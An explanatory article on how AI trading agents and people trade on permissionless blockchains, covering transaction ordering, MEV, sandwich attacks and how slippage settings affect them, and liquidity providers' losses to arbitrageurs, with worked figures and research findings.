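# AI trading agents in permissionless crypto markets

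## What protections do permissionless crypto markets leave out?

A permissionless market consists of programs on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in agreement. Anyone with a wallet, the software that holds the keys to an account, can trade there without approval. The best-known blockchain of this kind is Ethereum, where people swap its currency, ether (ETH), for thousands of other tokens. One is USDC, which the company Circle issues and redeems at one US dollar each.

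The programs cannot distinguish people from software, and automated traders have used these markets for years. Most are conventional bots that follow fixed rules. A newer kind is the AI trading agent, in which a language model chooses the trades and software signs and sends them. The model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, but the blockchain carries out a valid signed instruction exactly as written. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, compares a blockchain transaction with an ordinary request to a web service. A program that gets a wrong weather reading loses little and can ask again, whereas a mistaken transaction can cause a permanent loss. Other traders profit from such mistakes, and whoever holds the private key controls the money.

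### One swap, from wallet to settlement

Suppose a trader wants to turn 100,000 USDC into ETH. The wallet drafts a transaction containing the address of the exchange program, an instruction for it and a fee offer. At this stage, only the trader, the wallet and any service that supplies its price quotes can see the trade. The instruction is a string of hexadecimal characters, and ethereum.org's developer page *Transactions* warns of "blind signing", in which people approve something they cannot read. A newer standard lets wallets show a sentence instead, such as "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH" (WETH is ether in token form). The trader's slippage tolerance sets this minimum. It is the largest shortfall from the quoted amount that the trader will accept, and the program cancels the trade if the shortfall is larger.

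When a trader approves a transaction, their wallet signs it with the private key, and the network requires no other consent. An AI trading agent's software approves and signs transactions itself, often with no person watching.

The wallet then sends the signed transaction to a node, one of the computers that run the network. Normally the node passes it on to its neighbours and it waits in the mempool, where anyone can see the trade before it happens. The wallet can instead use a private channel, which sends the transaction only to selected intermediaries. Most users never make this choice themselves. MetaMask, a popular wallet, sends Ethereum transactions through its own private service by default (Canidio and Pahari, 2025, *Becoming Immutable*). Even on a private channel, the operator and every builder who receives the transaction can see the trade before it happens.

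Block builders choose and order the transactions in most Ethereum blocks, which are added about every 12 seconds. Searchers, who are usually automated traders, scan pending transactions for chances to profit and send builders short sequences of transactions in a fixed order. Builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have them accepted. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 92.5% of Ethereum blocks were produced this way as of December 2025. The bids go to a relay, an intermediary that checks each block and forwards the best offer to the proposer, the participant whose turn it is to extend the chain. The proposer signs without reading the transactions, because it sees only a cryptographic commitment to the list before choosing, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of Ethereum's block-building process. The builder can therefore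 reorder a swap and the relay can read it, but the proposer can do neither if the relay withholds the block's contents until it has the signature.

Once the block is published, everyone can read it, and the other validators (participants who have locked up ETH as a deposit) vote on it. The block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the deposited ETH have voted for it. ethereum.org's page *Single slot finality* puts the wait at about 15 minutes, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* puts it at 13 to 19 minutes. Until then, the latest blocks can still be reshuffled. Afterwards, reversing the block would destroy at least a third of all deposited ETH. The foundation also describes an earlier signal, after roughly 13 seconds, that is reliable if messages arrive promptly and honest validators hold at least 75% of the deposits.

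Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Some of it comes from price gaps between exchanges, and trades that exploit these gaps also bring the prices closer together. ethereum.org's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes a searcher who turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH this way. Other MEV comes at a trader's expense. In a sandwich attack, a searcher buys just before a victim's purchase, which raises the price the victim pays, and sells just after it.

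The order of transactions in a block can affect users substantially even when nobody is attacking. Canidio and Pahari obtained 15,097 losing blocks that builders had submitted through one relay over about eight minutes on an afternoon in December 2024, and simulated the outcome of each. About 21% of user transactions appeared in some candidate block but missed the winning one, and so had to wait. For half of the swaps, the price barely depended on which block won. For 7% of them, at least a third of the simulated outcomes were more than 1% away from that swap's average price. Such a short sample is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a swap's price can still be unsettled after the user signs it.

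Other blockchains handle pending transactions differently. According to *No Place to Hide* (2026), Base and Arbitrum each have a single operator that orders all transactions in a queue outsiders cannot see. Solana and Monad have no network-wide mempool, and trades go directly to the validators due to produce the next blocks. Tron has a public mempool but orders transactions by arrival, so an attacker cannot buy a better place with a higher fee.

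### The formula behind the price

The other party to the swap is a program, an automated market maker (AMM), which holds two or more tokens and sets their exchange rate by a formula. Liquidity providers have deposited those tokens and earn fees from the people who trade against them. The simplest widely used formula is the constant product: multiply the two reserves, and the result must be the same after a trade as before it. If a pool holds $x$ of one token and $y$ of another, a trader who deposits $\Delta x$ receives $\Delta y$, where

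$$(x + \Delta x)(y - \Delta y) = xy \quad\text{and so}\quad \Delta y = \frac{y\,\Delta x}{x + \Delta x}.$$

A pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges no fee. The ratio of its reserves sets the price at 2,000 USDC per ETH. At that price, 100,000 USDC would buy 50 ETH, but the formula gives 1,000 × 100,000 / 2,100,000, or 47.62 ETH. The trader pays 2,100 USDC per ETH on average because the purchase itself moves the price. The pool now holds 952.38 ETH and 2,100,000 USDC, so the price for the next small trade is 2,205 USDC per ETH.

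Price impact depends on the size of the trade relative to the pool. If a trader deposits a fraction $d$ of the reserve, the average price paid is $1+d$ times the starting price, and the price afterwards is $(1+d)^2$ times the starting price. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) gives a consistent example, in which a deposit of 10% of the reserve moves the price by 21%. With ten times as much of both tokens in the pool, the same 100,000 USDC would buy 49.75 ETH.

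If the trader sells the 47.62 ETH back at once, with no other trade in between, the pool returns exactly 100,000 USDC, so nobody has stolen the missing 2.38 ETH. Real pools also charge fees, which *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) handles by counting only part of the deposit when calculating the payment. With a 0.3% fee, the trader would get 47.48 ETH.

Under this formula, a place in the queue is also worth money. If a stranger's purchase of the same size goes through first, the stranger gets the 47.62 ETH and our trader gets 43.29. A slippage tolerance of 1% would cancel our trader's purchase in that case, because the minimum would be 47.14 ETH. This limit is the main protection inside the swap itself, and the trader, the wallet or the agent's software has to set it sensibly in advance.

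### Cards, stocks and swaps

Institutions provide several protections to people who pay by credit card or buy shares through a broker. The details below apply mainly to the United States.

| Protection | Credit-card purchase | Stock order through a broker | Swap in an AMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the money back | The card issuer can take a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank (a chargeback) | No general right to undo a purchase | None |
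| Cancelling an obvious error | The issuer must look into billing errors | The exchange can cancel trades at prices far from the market | None once the block is final |
| Duty of an intermediary | The issuer must follow dispute rules | The broker must seek the best price reasonably available | No broker, and no settled duty on searchers or builders |
| Somewhere to complain | The issuer, then a regulator or ombudsman | The broker, then arbitration or a regulator | No body with power over the pool |

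These protections have limits. After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US exchanges and their regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from the stocks' prices shortly before. But when faulty software lost the broker Knight Capital about $440 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Regulated markets leave traders with many of the losses from their own mistakes, but unlike an AMM, they have someone with the authority to review a bad trade and decide whether to cancel it.

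A registered broker who trades on-chain for a customer still has a broker's duties, but how they apply there is less clear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has asked the public whether rules on brokers' execution need changing for on-chain trading and how firms should assess MEV, as quoted in a reply letter from the crypto investment firm Paradigm (2025). Someone who trades directly from a wallet has no broker to owe them these duties.

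A direct swap has no chargeback, no authority that cancels erroneous trades, no broker with duties to the trader, and no complaints body that can order a remedy. Transactions can be reversed only in rare cases, but the law still applies, and a court can fine or imprison a thief or order repayment out of other funds even without a reversal.

In November 2026 a US judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of wire fraud and money laundering. In April 2023 they had used their own Ethereum validator and a design flaw in relay software to take about $25 million from MEV bots in 12 seconds. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged them in May 2024 and that a first trial ended with a deadlocked jury. Clarke found no proof of a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires, and described Ethereum as a place "without the safeguards that exist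 in regulated markets". The ruling left open whether the brothers had broken laws that prosecutors had not invoked, so it does not establish that such schemes are legal. It does suggest that fraud law is poorly suited to schemes that exploit how code behaves without telling a lie. A naive trader who loses money to a searcher may be the victim of such a scheme.

### Incoherence, and what these markets might test

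Philosophers and economists call an agent incoherent if its preferences or probabilities violate the consistency rules of rational choice. Such an agent can lose money again and again. In the standard example, its preferences form a cycle. It prefers token B to token A, C to B, and A to C, each time strongly enough to pay 1 USDC for the swap. Suppose it starts with A and 100 USDC. It pays 1 USDC to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It then has A again, but only 97 USDC. After 33 rounds it has A and 1 USDC.

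A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it certain to be worse off. It works only if the agent judges each offer on its own, without looking ahead, and its preferences stay the same as it loses money. An agent that noticed the pattern could refuse the next trade.

Something similar can happen on-chain without anyone setting a trap. An agent that repeatedly trades in a circle through three tokens, in pools with a 0.3% fee, loses about 0.9% of its holdings to liquidity providers each time around, before any price impact. These trades would not show that the agent is incoherent, since it may have changed its mind on new information each time. The trader who got 43.29 ETH instead of 47.62 may also have consistent preferences and just not know how the queue works.

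Some arguments about rational agents suppose that exploitation pushes agents towards coherence, because incoherent agents keep losing until they change or run out of money. Permissionless markets look like an unplanned test of this idea, with every trade recorded on a public ledger. If exploitation makes agents more coherent anywhere, it should do so in these markets, because many pending trades are visible, searchers compete to profit from errors in every block, and losses are rarely reversed.

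However, the experiment has no control group. A proper one would be similar agents, with the same models, instructions and starting money, trading in a market where brokers owe them duties and someone can cancel a bad trade. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell why agents trade better over time in an unprotected market, if they do. They may have learned from their losses, the models may have improved for unrelated reasons, or owners may have switched off the worst agents, which would raise the average even if no agent had learned anything.

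## How does a sandwich attack work, and what does a careless slippage setting cost?

The victim's slippage tolerance decides how much a searcher can take in a sandwich attack.

The earlier purchase spent 100,000 USDC in the fee-free pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. The quote was 47.62 ETH, and a 1% slippage tolerance set the minimum at 47.14 ETH. The transaction contains that minimum, so anyone who sees the transaction in the mempool can read the minimum.

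### The three trades

The searcher first works out the largest purchase that can go ahead of the trader's without pushing the trader below the minimum. Here it is 10,321 USDC. The trades then run in this order:

| Trade | Pays | Receives | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searcher buys | 10,321 USDC | 5.134 ETH | 994.87 ETH and 2,010,321 USDC |
| 2. Trader buys | 100,000 USDC | 47.143 ETH | 947.72 ETH and 2,110,321 USDC |
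| 3. Searcher sells | 5.134 ETH | 11,371 USDC | 952.86 ETH and 2,098,951 USDC |

The searcher ends with no ETH and about 1,050 USDC more than at the start. The trader receives 0.476 ETH less than quoted, which is worth about as much as the searcher gained.

A shortcut gives the profit without following each trade. Suppose the pool starts with $X$ ETH and $Y$ USDC, and $k = XY$. The trader pays $d$, the honest quote is $q$ and the tolerance is $s$. The searcher sells back all the ETH it bought, so the only ETH that leaves the pool for good is the trader's $(1-s)q$. The constant-product formula then fixes how much USDC the pool must still hold, and the searcher keeps the rest:

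$$\text{profit} = (Y + d) - \frac{k}{X - (1-s)q}.$$

With a tolerance of 1%, the attacker's profit is 2,100,000 − 2,098,951, or about 1,050 USDC. With 5%, it is about 5,240 USDC. The profit grows almost in proportion to the tolerance.

The searcher pays the pool fee twice, so a 0.3% fee cuts the profit at 1% tolerance slightly, to about 980 USDC before network charges. The same fee makes small trades unprofitable to attack. A purchase worth a fraction $r$ of the pool's reserve raises the price by about $2r$, and two fees cost the searcher about 0.6%. The attack therefore loses money unless the victim's purchase is larger than about 0.3% of the reserve, or 6,000 USDC in this pool. Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges*, calculated a similar threshold for a real pool on Uniswap, the largest AMM exchange on Ethereum. The pool held 7,378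 ETH, and the smallest trade worth attacking was 24.26 ETH, or 0.33% of that.

Here too, the trader's preferences can be consistent. The trader made the mistake of publishing the worst price they would accept, like a house buyer who tells the seller their top offer before bargaining starts.

### From a forum post to 1.8 million attacks

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the attack in *Improving front running resistance of x\*y=k market makers* (2018), months before Uniswap opened in November 2018. In his example, a pool holds 10 units each of tokens A and B, and a user pays 1 A expecting 0.909 B. A miner, the party that assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time, spends 1 A first, which leaves the user with 0.758 B. The miner then sells just enough B to recover the 1 A and keeps 0.152 B.

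The same post calls the constant-product design "provably resistant to money pumping" because no series of trades can move the pool off its curve. Nobody can drain the pool by trading in circles, but its users can still lose to whoever controls the order of trades. Buterin proposed keeping separate prices for buyers and sellers until the end of each block. In the example, the miner would then lose about 0.2 coins on the attack, although the user would still get the worse price.

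*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term MEV, which then stood for "miner extractable value". The paper describes bots that raised their fee offers within seconds to outbid each other for first place in a block. It estimates that the bots earned at least $6 million from one kind of trade, in which a single transaction buys and resells tokens for a certain gain. That figure does not cover sandwiches, but some of the opportunities came from similar carelessness. In November 2018, somebody offered ten times the market rate for an obscure token, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token from someone else and filled the offer in the same transaction.

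Zhou and colleagues published the first formal analysis of sandwich attacks and tested them on the live network, using their own trades as the victims. At the time, about 79% of miners ordered transactions by fee, so an attacker could usually place one trade ahead of the victim's by offering a slightly higher fee and another behind it by offering a slightly lower one. Of 20 ordinary sandwich attacks, 11 worked fully, 8 worked with some of the trades landing in a later block, and one failed.

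A version of the attack for liquidity providers also worked in all 20 tests. The provider withdraws its deposit just before the victim's trade and puts it back afterwards. The withdrawal shrinks the pool, which gives the victim a worse price. In one calculated case, a provider with 26.58% of a pool could gain up to 0.28 ETH from a victim's purchase of 100 ETH, compared with the 0.08 ETH in fees it would have earned by leaving its deposit in place.

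These early attackers risked having their transactions land in the wrong position in the block. Flashbots, a service that passes searchers' transactions directly to block producers, removed most of that risk. A searcher can copy the victim's transaction from the mempool and submit it together with both of its own, in a fixed order (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022, *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*). Competition between searchers does not help the victim. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, competition among ten attackers cut each one's expected profit by 91.5%, partly because they bid up fees, but the victim's loss still depended on the victim's slippage tolerance.

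Patrick Züst counted more than 84,000 sandwiched Uniswap transactions in April 2021 (cited in Heimbach and Wattenhofer). Züst also found that attackers earned at least 64,217 ETH between May 2020 and May 2021. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) confirmed 117,581 attacks on trades in the public mempool in November and December 2024, or about 1,900 a day.

*No Place to Hide*, the longest count, found 1,786,785 sandwiches by 195 bots in Ethereum's public mempool between July 2023 and June 2026, or about 1,630 a day. Of these attacks, 98.9% were profitable before network fees, and the median profit was around $10. Most victims therefore lose far less than the trader in the example.

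The total depends heavily on what counts as a sandwich bot. The study includes a bot only if at least a quarter of its swaps belong to sandwiches, which excludes ordinary high-frequency traders. Raising that threshold to a third would cut the total to 0.76 million, mostly because one bot with 985,291 attacks would drop out. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would raise the total to 2.74 million. The method also counts an attack on two pools at once as two sandwiches.

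The daily number fell sharply over the three years. This is weak evidence that traders learned to set better limits, because far fewer trades were on view. The share of Ethereum swaps that passed through the public mempool fell from 60% to under 20% over the same period. (Searchers also manage to attack some of the trades that users send privately.)

### When the limit is too tight

A tolerance of zero would prevent the sandwich, but it would also cancel the trade whenever anyone else bought first. Even with a tolerance of 0.008%, a stranger's purchase of 82 USDC would cancel the 100,000 USDC trade in the example. The trader would pay a network fee for the failed attempt, wait for another block and perhaps face a worse price.

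Heimbach and Wattenhofer treat the choice as a game between a trader and an attacker, and compare two limits. The first is the tolerance below which no attack can pay. A sandwich needs two transactions from the attacker, and each costs at least the base fee $b$, the minimum that the network charges for a swap. The attacker's profit cannot exceed the victim's loss, which is at most the tolerance times the quote. No attack is worthwhile if the tolerance is below

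$$s_a = \frac{2b}{q},$$

where $b$ and $q$ are in the same currency. With a base fee of $4, this limit is 80% for a $10 trade, 0.8% for a $1,000 trade and 0.008% for a $100,000 trade. If the base fee fell to 10 cents, the limit for the $1,000 trade would be only 0.02%.

The second limit takes account of failed trades. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, the trader can expect $p/(1-p)$ failures before one succeeds. A failed swap uses about a quarter of the usual fee, and the base fee can rise by up to 12.5% from one block to the next. The price may also have moved by the time the trader tries again. If $E$ is the average price move when a trade fails, expressed as a fraction of the quote, the second limit is

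$$s_r = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{(0.25 + 0.125)\,b}{q} + E\right).$$

A lower tolerance makes failure more likely, so $p$ depends on the tolerance. The trader therefore has to search for the tolerance at which the expected cost of failures equals the most a sandwich could take. The pool's last 2,000 blocks, or about seven hours, give a good estimate of how likely failure is.

The trader chooses a tolerance by comparing the two limits. If $s_r$ is lower than $s_a$, the trader sets the tolerance just below $s_a$, where no attack is profitable and failures cost little. Otherwise no setting avoids both problems, and the trader uses $s_r$, which allows a small sandwich attack. This mostly happens with large trades, which Heimbach and Wattenhofer recommend splitting anyway because of their effect on the price.

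They tested the rule against Uniswap's default of 0.5% by simulating trades of five sizes in eight pools, in each of 120,000 blocks from January 2021. Prices hardly moved from one block to the next. In the busiest pool, which traded USDC against ETH, the average change was about 0.018%. The results for that pool show what the rule gains and what it costs:

| | $1,000 trade | $10,000 trade | $100,000 trade |
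|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost with the 0.5% default | $0.02 | $51 | $501 |
| Average cost with the rule | $0.004 | $1.40 | $32 |
| Trades that failed at least once, default | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Trades that failed at least once, rule | 0.03% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The default slippage setting was reasonable for a $1,000 trade, where it was below the safe limit of 0.8%. For a $10,000 trade, it was more than six times the safe limit for that size.

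The simulated costs of the default 0.5% slippage tolerance are probably too high, however. Heimbach and Wattenhofer counted a trade as attacked whenever the tolerance left the attacker more than two base fees, and assumed that the victim lost the full 0.5%. This ignores the pool's own fee. By their formulas, a $10,000 trade in a pool with reserves of tens of millions of dollars is too small to sandwich profitably by itself, whatever its tolerance. Their figures for such trades are best read as upper bounds.

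### Who chooses the setting?

Many traders never choose a slippage tolerance. Zhou and colleagues estimated the settings behind Uniswap trades over 158 days in 2019 and found that most were close to 1%, the default at the time. In November 2019, they told Uniswap about the attacks, which led to tighter protections. The default in their later experiments was 0.5%.

An attacker with no rivals could have profited from 7.4% of the 105,161 sampled trades, making about $441,000. This estimate does not separate traders who kept the default slippage setting from those who chose their own, so it is unclear what share of the losses the default explains. The clustering around 1% does show that whoever sets the default in effect sets the tolerance for most users. Zhou and colleagues point out that no single default is safe, because a low one lets only a few trades per block succeed and a high one lets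 attackers profit.

Warnings can also mislead users. When Heimbach and Wattenhofer entered the setting that their rule recommends for a $10,000 trade, Uniswap's interface warned that the trade might fail and suggested a higher tolerance. For trades of $10 and $100, it warned of attacks that could not have made a profit.

Developers of AI trading agents also have to choose a slippage tolerance, though their toolkits often set a default. *Swaps*, part of Coinbase's developer wallet documentation, gives a default of 1% when a program omits the setting. An agent toolkit described in Arqen's *Smart Swap Action* also uses 1%. The developer kit for Arc, Circle's blockchain, uses 3%, and its documentation notes that a tolerance of zero makes more transactions fail. thirdweb, another developer platform, calculates a tolerance for each swap unless the developer supplies one. The notice *Custom Slippage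 Tolerance* warns that lower values could make swaps fail.

Some tools don't let the model choose the slippage tolerance. Base's *Swap Tokens* describes one such tool, which lets AI assistants prepare swaps on Base and other blockchains. The assistant supplies the two tokens, the amount and the blockchain, and the user must review and approve every swap. Base also gives developers a sample order for a different exchange, o1.exchange, and a developer who copies it will get a 3% tolerance with MEV protection switched on.

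People who set their own slippage tolerance can choose badly as well. The Base app accepts any value from 0.5% to 99%, according to Coinbase's *Swap advanced features*. DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 AI agents traded their owners' ETH, allowed values from 0.10% to 50%. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, report that software outside the model enforced the owner's limit, so an agent could not exceed it.

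The table shows what these settings would cost on the 100,000 USDC purchase, assuming the pool charges no fee and the trade is visible in the public mempool.

| Tolerance | Where the setting appears | Least ETH the trader accepts | Searcher's first purchase (USDC) | Searcher's profit (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Lowest setting in DX Terminal Pro | 47.57 | 1,025 | 105 |
| 0.5% | Uniswap's default in 2021 | 47.38 | 5,141 | 525 |
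| 1% | Default in the Coinbase and Arqen tools | 47.14 | 10,321 | 1,049 |
| 3% | Default in the Arc kit | 46.19 | 31,441 | 3,145 |
| 50% | Highest setting in DX Terminal Pro | 23.81 | 848,707 | 51,220 |

Sandwich attacks are less of a danger where outsiders cannot see pending trades, as on Base, where DX Terminal Pro ran. Each swap in the event also cost 2.3% in fees, so an attacker, who has to swap twice, would have needed to recover about 4.6% to profit. With thousands of agents trading the same 12 tokens, a loose slippage setting probably exposed owners more to sudden price moves than to sandwiches. On Ethereum's public mempool, the same 50% setting could cost a trader half of a large purchase. A limit outside the model stops an agent from raising the tolerance after a failed trade, but it protects the owner only if the owner has set it sensibly.

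## Why do passive liquidity providers lose to arbitrageurs?

Liquidity providers can lose money to arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between exchanges, because an AMM changes its price only when somebody trades. If ETH becomes more expensive on other exchanges, the pool still offers it at the old price. Arbitrageurs buy ETH from the pool until the gap closes, and their profit comes out of the providers' deposits.

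If the fee-free pool again holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, and the price of ETH elsewhere jumps from 2,000 to 2,200 USDC, an arbitrageur buys ETH from the pool until its price there is also 2,200. Under the constant-product formula, the arbitrageur pays 97,618 USDC for 46.54 ETH, an average price of 2,098. The providers end up 4,765 USDC worse off than if they had sold the same ETH at the new price, and the arbitrageur can keep that difference by reselling the ETH elsewhere.

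*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) named this loss. It compares the pool with an imaginary "rebalancing" portfolio that starts with the same tokens and always holds as much ETH as the pool, but trades at the outside market price. Both gain and lose equally from changes in the price of ETH, so the gap between them, loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR), is only what the pool loses by trading at out-of-date prices.

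### From one jump to a daily rate

Let $x(P)$ be the amount of ETH in the pool when the market price is $P$, and let $V(P)$ be the pool's total value. If the price rises by a small amount $\Delta P$, the pool sells about $|x'(P)|\,\Delta P$ of ETH. The pool's price climbs from $P$ to $P+\Delta P$ during the sale, so it sells at about $P+\Delta P/2$ on average. The rebalancing portfolio sells at $P+\Delta P$. The pool's shortfall is

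$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|x'(P)|\,(\Delta P)^2.$$

A fall in price costs the providers as much as a rise, because the pool then buys ETH for too much. Over a short time $dt$, $(\Delta P)^2$ averages $\sigma^2P^2\,dt$, where $\sigma$ is the volatility, the typical size of percentage price changes. Since $x(P)$ equals the slope $V'(P)$, the rate of loss is

$$-\frac{\sigma^2P^2\,V''(P)}{2}.$$

For a constant-product pool, $V(P)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{P}$, and the formula gives a loss of $\sigma^2/8$ of the pool's value per unit of time. A $1 million pool loses about $312 a day before fees at a daily volatility of 5%, and $1,250 at 10%.

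The formula assumes that arbitrageurs can trade any amount elsewhere without moving the price. *Arbitrage with bounded liquidity* (Schlegel, 2025) drops this assumption. If the other market is a constant-product pool ten times as deep, arbitrageurs make 10% less.

Since version 3, Uniswap has let providers restrict their deposit to a price range. A provider who covers only prices between 1,653 and 2,420 USDC needs one eleventh of the capital of a provider who covers all prices to offer the same trades around 2,000. While the price stays near 2,000, both the fees and the loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR) per dollar deposited are therefore eleven times as large.

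### A loss that seems to disappear

Crypto traders more often talk about "impermanent loss", which compares the pool with keeping the original tokens. After the single jump to 2,200, both measures give a loss of 4,765 USDC. If ETH then falls back to 2,000, an arbitrageur buys 46.54 ETH elsewhere for 93,075 USDC and sells it to the pool for 97,618. The pool again holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so the impermanent loss is zero. But arbitrageurs have made about 9,300 USDC in total, which the rebalancing portfolio would have earned by selling at 2,200 and buying back at 2,000.

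A liquidity pool's apparent performance depends heavily on how it is measured. Milionis and colleagues examined Uniswap's version 2 pool for ETH and USDC from August 2021 to July 2022. Its raw return was −6.2% a year, but measured against the ETH it held at the start, the return was +17.5%. Fees minus loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR) came to +8.2%, so in this pool the fees more than made up for the losses to arbitrageurs.

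### What fees and faster blocks change

A trading fee protects the pool because arbitrage is profitable only when the price gap is larger than the fee. Shorter block times also reduce the loss. Arbitrageurs can trade only when a block is produced, so with short blocks the gap usually exceeds the fee only slightly before someone corrects the pool's price, and the loss depends on the square of that excess.

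Nezlobin and Tassy (2025), in *Loss-Versus-Rebalancing Under Deterministic and Generalized Block-Times*, worked out the average loss for blocks at fixed intervals. For a constant-product pool with fee $f$, their result becomes

$$\text{loss per block} \approx \frac{\sigma_b^2}{8}\,V\times\frac{1}{1+1.716\,f/\sigma_b},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the volatility over one block. The last factor is the share of LVR that remains after arbitrageurs have paid the fee. Applied to the $1 million pool at 5% daily volatility, the formula gives these losses per day:

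| Pool fee | 12-second blocks | 2-second blocks | 0.2-second blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $312 | $312 | $312 |
| 0.05% | $127 | $68 | $25 |
| 0.3% | $32 | $14 | $5 |

With 12-second blocks and a 0.3% fee, the providers break even if other traders swap about $10,700 a day. With a 0.05% fee, they need about $254,000 a day in swaps. A higher fee may drive those traders to a cheaper pool.

Regular block spacing also reduces liquidity providers' losses. Nezlobin and Tassy show that, for a given average block time, fixed intervals minimise the loss when price moves within a block are small compared with the fee. Losses are up to 17.4% lower than when blocks arrive at random. Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023) had already solved the case of random arrivals in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, showing that losses shrink with the square root of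 the block time once blocks are fast.

Shorter block times reduce providers' losses less with real prices than these models predict. Fritsch and Canidio (2024), in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, replayed six months of prices from Binance, a large centralised exchange. Cutting the block time from 12 seconds to 0.1 seconds reduced losses by 20% to 70%, depending on the tokens. For the example pool with a 0.05% fee, the formula predicts a reduction of more than 85%. The difference is probably because the models assume that prices move smoothly. When a real price jumps by more than the fee, arbitrageurs profit however short the block is.

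### Do the fees cover the loss?

Fritsch and Canidio also compared fees with simulated arbitrage losses for 2022 and 2023. In the busiest version 3 pool, which traded ETH against USDC at a 0.05% fee, fees were about 80% of losses. Most of the other large version 3 pools also earned less in fees than they lost, while some pools for less popular tokens earned about 50% more than they lost. The older version 2 pools did best, with fees around three times their losses in 2023. Fritsch and Canidio suggest that active providers, who can move their deposits around in version 3, take fees that would otherwise go to passive ones.

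Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Not All LPs Are Equal*, using data from busy Uniswap pools on Ethereum, Arbitrum and Base from February to November 2025. They classed a deposit as active if its owner withdrew it within 20 seconds. For each swap they calculated the markout, which is the value of what the pool received, including fees, minus the value of what it paid out, at Binance prices 15 seconds later. The table gives the results for ETH and USDC in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the amount traded.

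| Pool | Fee | All providers | Passive providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2, Ethereum | 0.3% | +9.32 | +9.32 |
| Version 3, Ethereum | 0.3% | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Version 3, Ethereum | 0.05% | −1.15 | −1.51 |
| Version 3, Arbitrum | 0.05% | −0.73 | −0.77 |
| Version 3, Base | 0.05% | −0.68 | −0.71 |
| Version 4, Ethereum | 0.05% | −3.03 | −3.07 |

A loss of 1.15 basis points is small on any one trade, but it added up to $5.4 million in the version 3 pool with the 0.05% fee. Across all the token pairs studied, passive providers made money in all five version 2 pools and lost money in 29 of the 33 pools of versions 3 and 4. Many of the estimates are noisy, however, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely below zero in only 13 of the 29 losing pools.

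The gap between passive providers and the pool as a whole explains only part of these losses, because providers as a group lost money in most of the pools in the table. The method probably understates the gap, because it misses active providers who spread their deposits over several addresses or leave them in place for more than 20 seconds.

### Who provides the liquidity, and why do they stay?

Blockchain records show addresses rather than people, so researchers sort providers by behaviour. Passive providers choose a wide price range and rarely change it, while active ones keep moving theirs to follow the price. The most active are "just-in-time" providers, who deposit immediately before a particular swap and withdraw right after it. They can pick trades that are unlikely to come from an arbitrageur and collect most of the fee on them.

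Faster blocks make this kind of selection easier. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) reports that after Base introduced Flashblocks, which confirm transactions every 200 milliseconds, active providers there cut the typical time between deposit and withdrawal by about 66% relative to those on Arbitrum. Shorter blocks shrink the total loss to arbitrageurs, but they may also leave passive providers with a larger share of it. Sadeghi and colleagues found only a small gap on Base, which suggests that this second effect was still minor in 2025.

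Fritsch and Canidio ask why anyone stays in pools where fees don't cover the loss, but leave the question open. One plausible answer is that the loss is hard to notice. At 5% daily volatility, a $1 million pool that is half ETH gains or loses about $25,000 on a typical day, while LVR is at most $312. In the version 2 pool that Milionis and colleagues studied, changes in the price of ETH accounted for 99.991% of the variation in returns. A provider who checks only the account balance will mostly see whether ETH went up or down. The fees, by contrast, are visible income, and the term "impermanent loss" suggests that the loss will go away if the provider waits.

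Some providers may also understand the loss and accept it for the fees, a coherent choice that was a good bargain in version 2.

### What the remedies recover

*Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (Ko and Jeong, 2026) cites an estimate that arbitrageurs made more than $230 million from out-of-date AMM prices between August 2023 and March 2025. Arbitrageurs pay much of such profit to validators by bidding for the first place in a block. Several designs try to return this money to liquidity providers or stop the pool from losing it.

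A pool could auction the right to arbitrage it. For a period of weeks, the winner might get the first trade in every block or trade without paying the fee. If enough arbitrageurs compete, they should bid roughly what they expect to earn, and the pool can pass the bids on to its providers. With few bidders, the providers would recover less. Milionis and colleagues describe such auctions but do not measure how much providers recover. They also discuss letting the pool copy the outside price from a data feed, which could remove most of the loss but would expose the pool to anyone who can manipulate the feed.

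A pool can also raise its fee when prices become volatile. By Nezlobin and Tassy's formula, raising the fee from 0.05% to 0.3% would cut the example pool's loss from about $723 to $233 on a day with 10% volatility and 12-second blocks. This works only if the pool detects the volatility in time, and ordinary traders also pay the higher fee.

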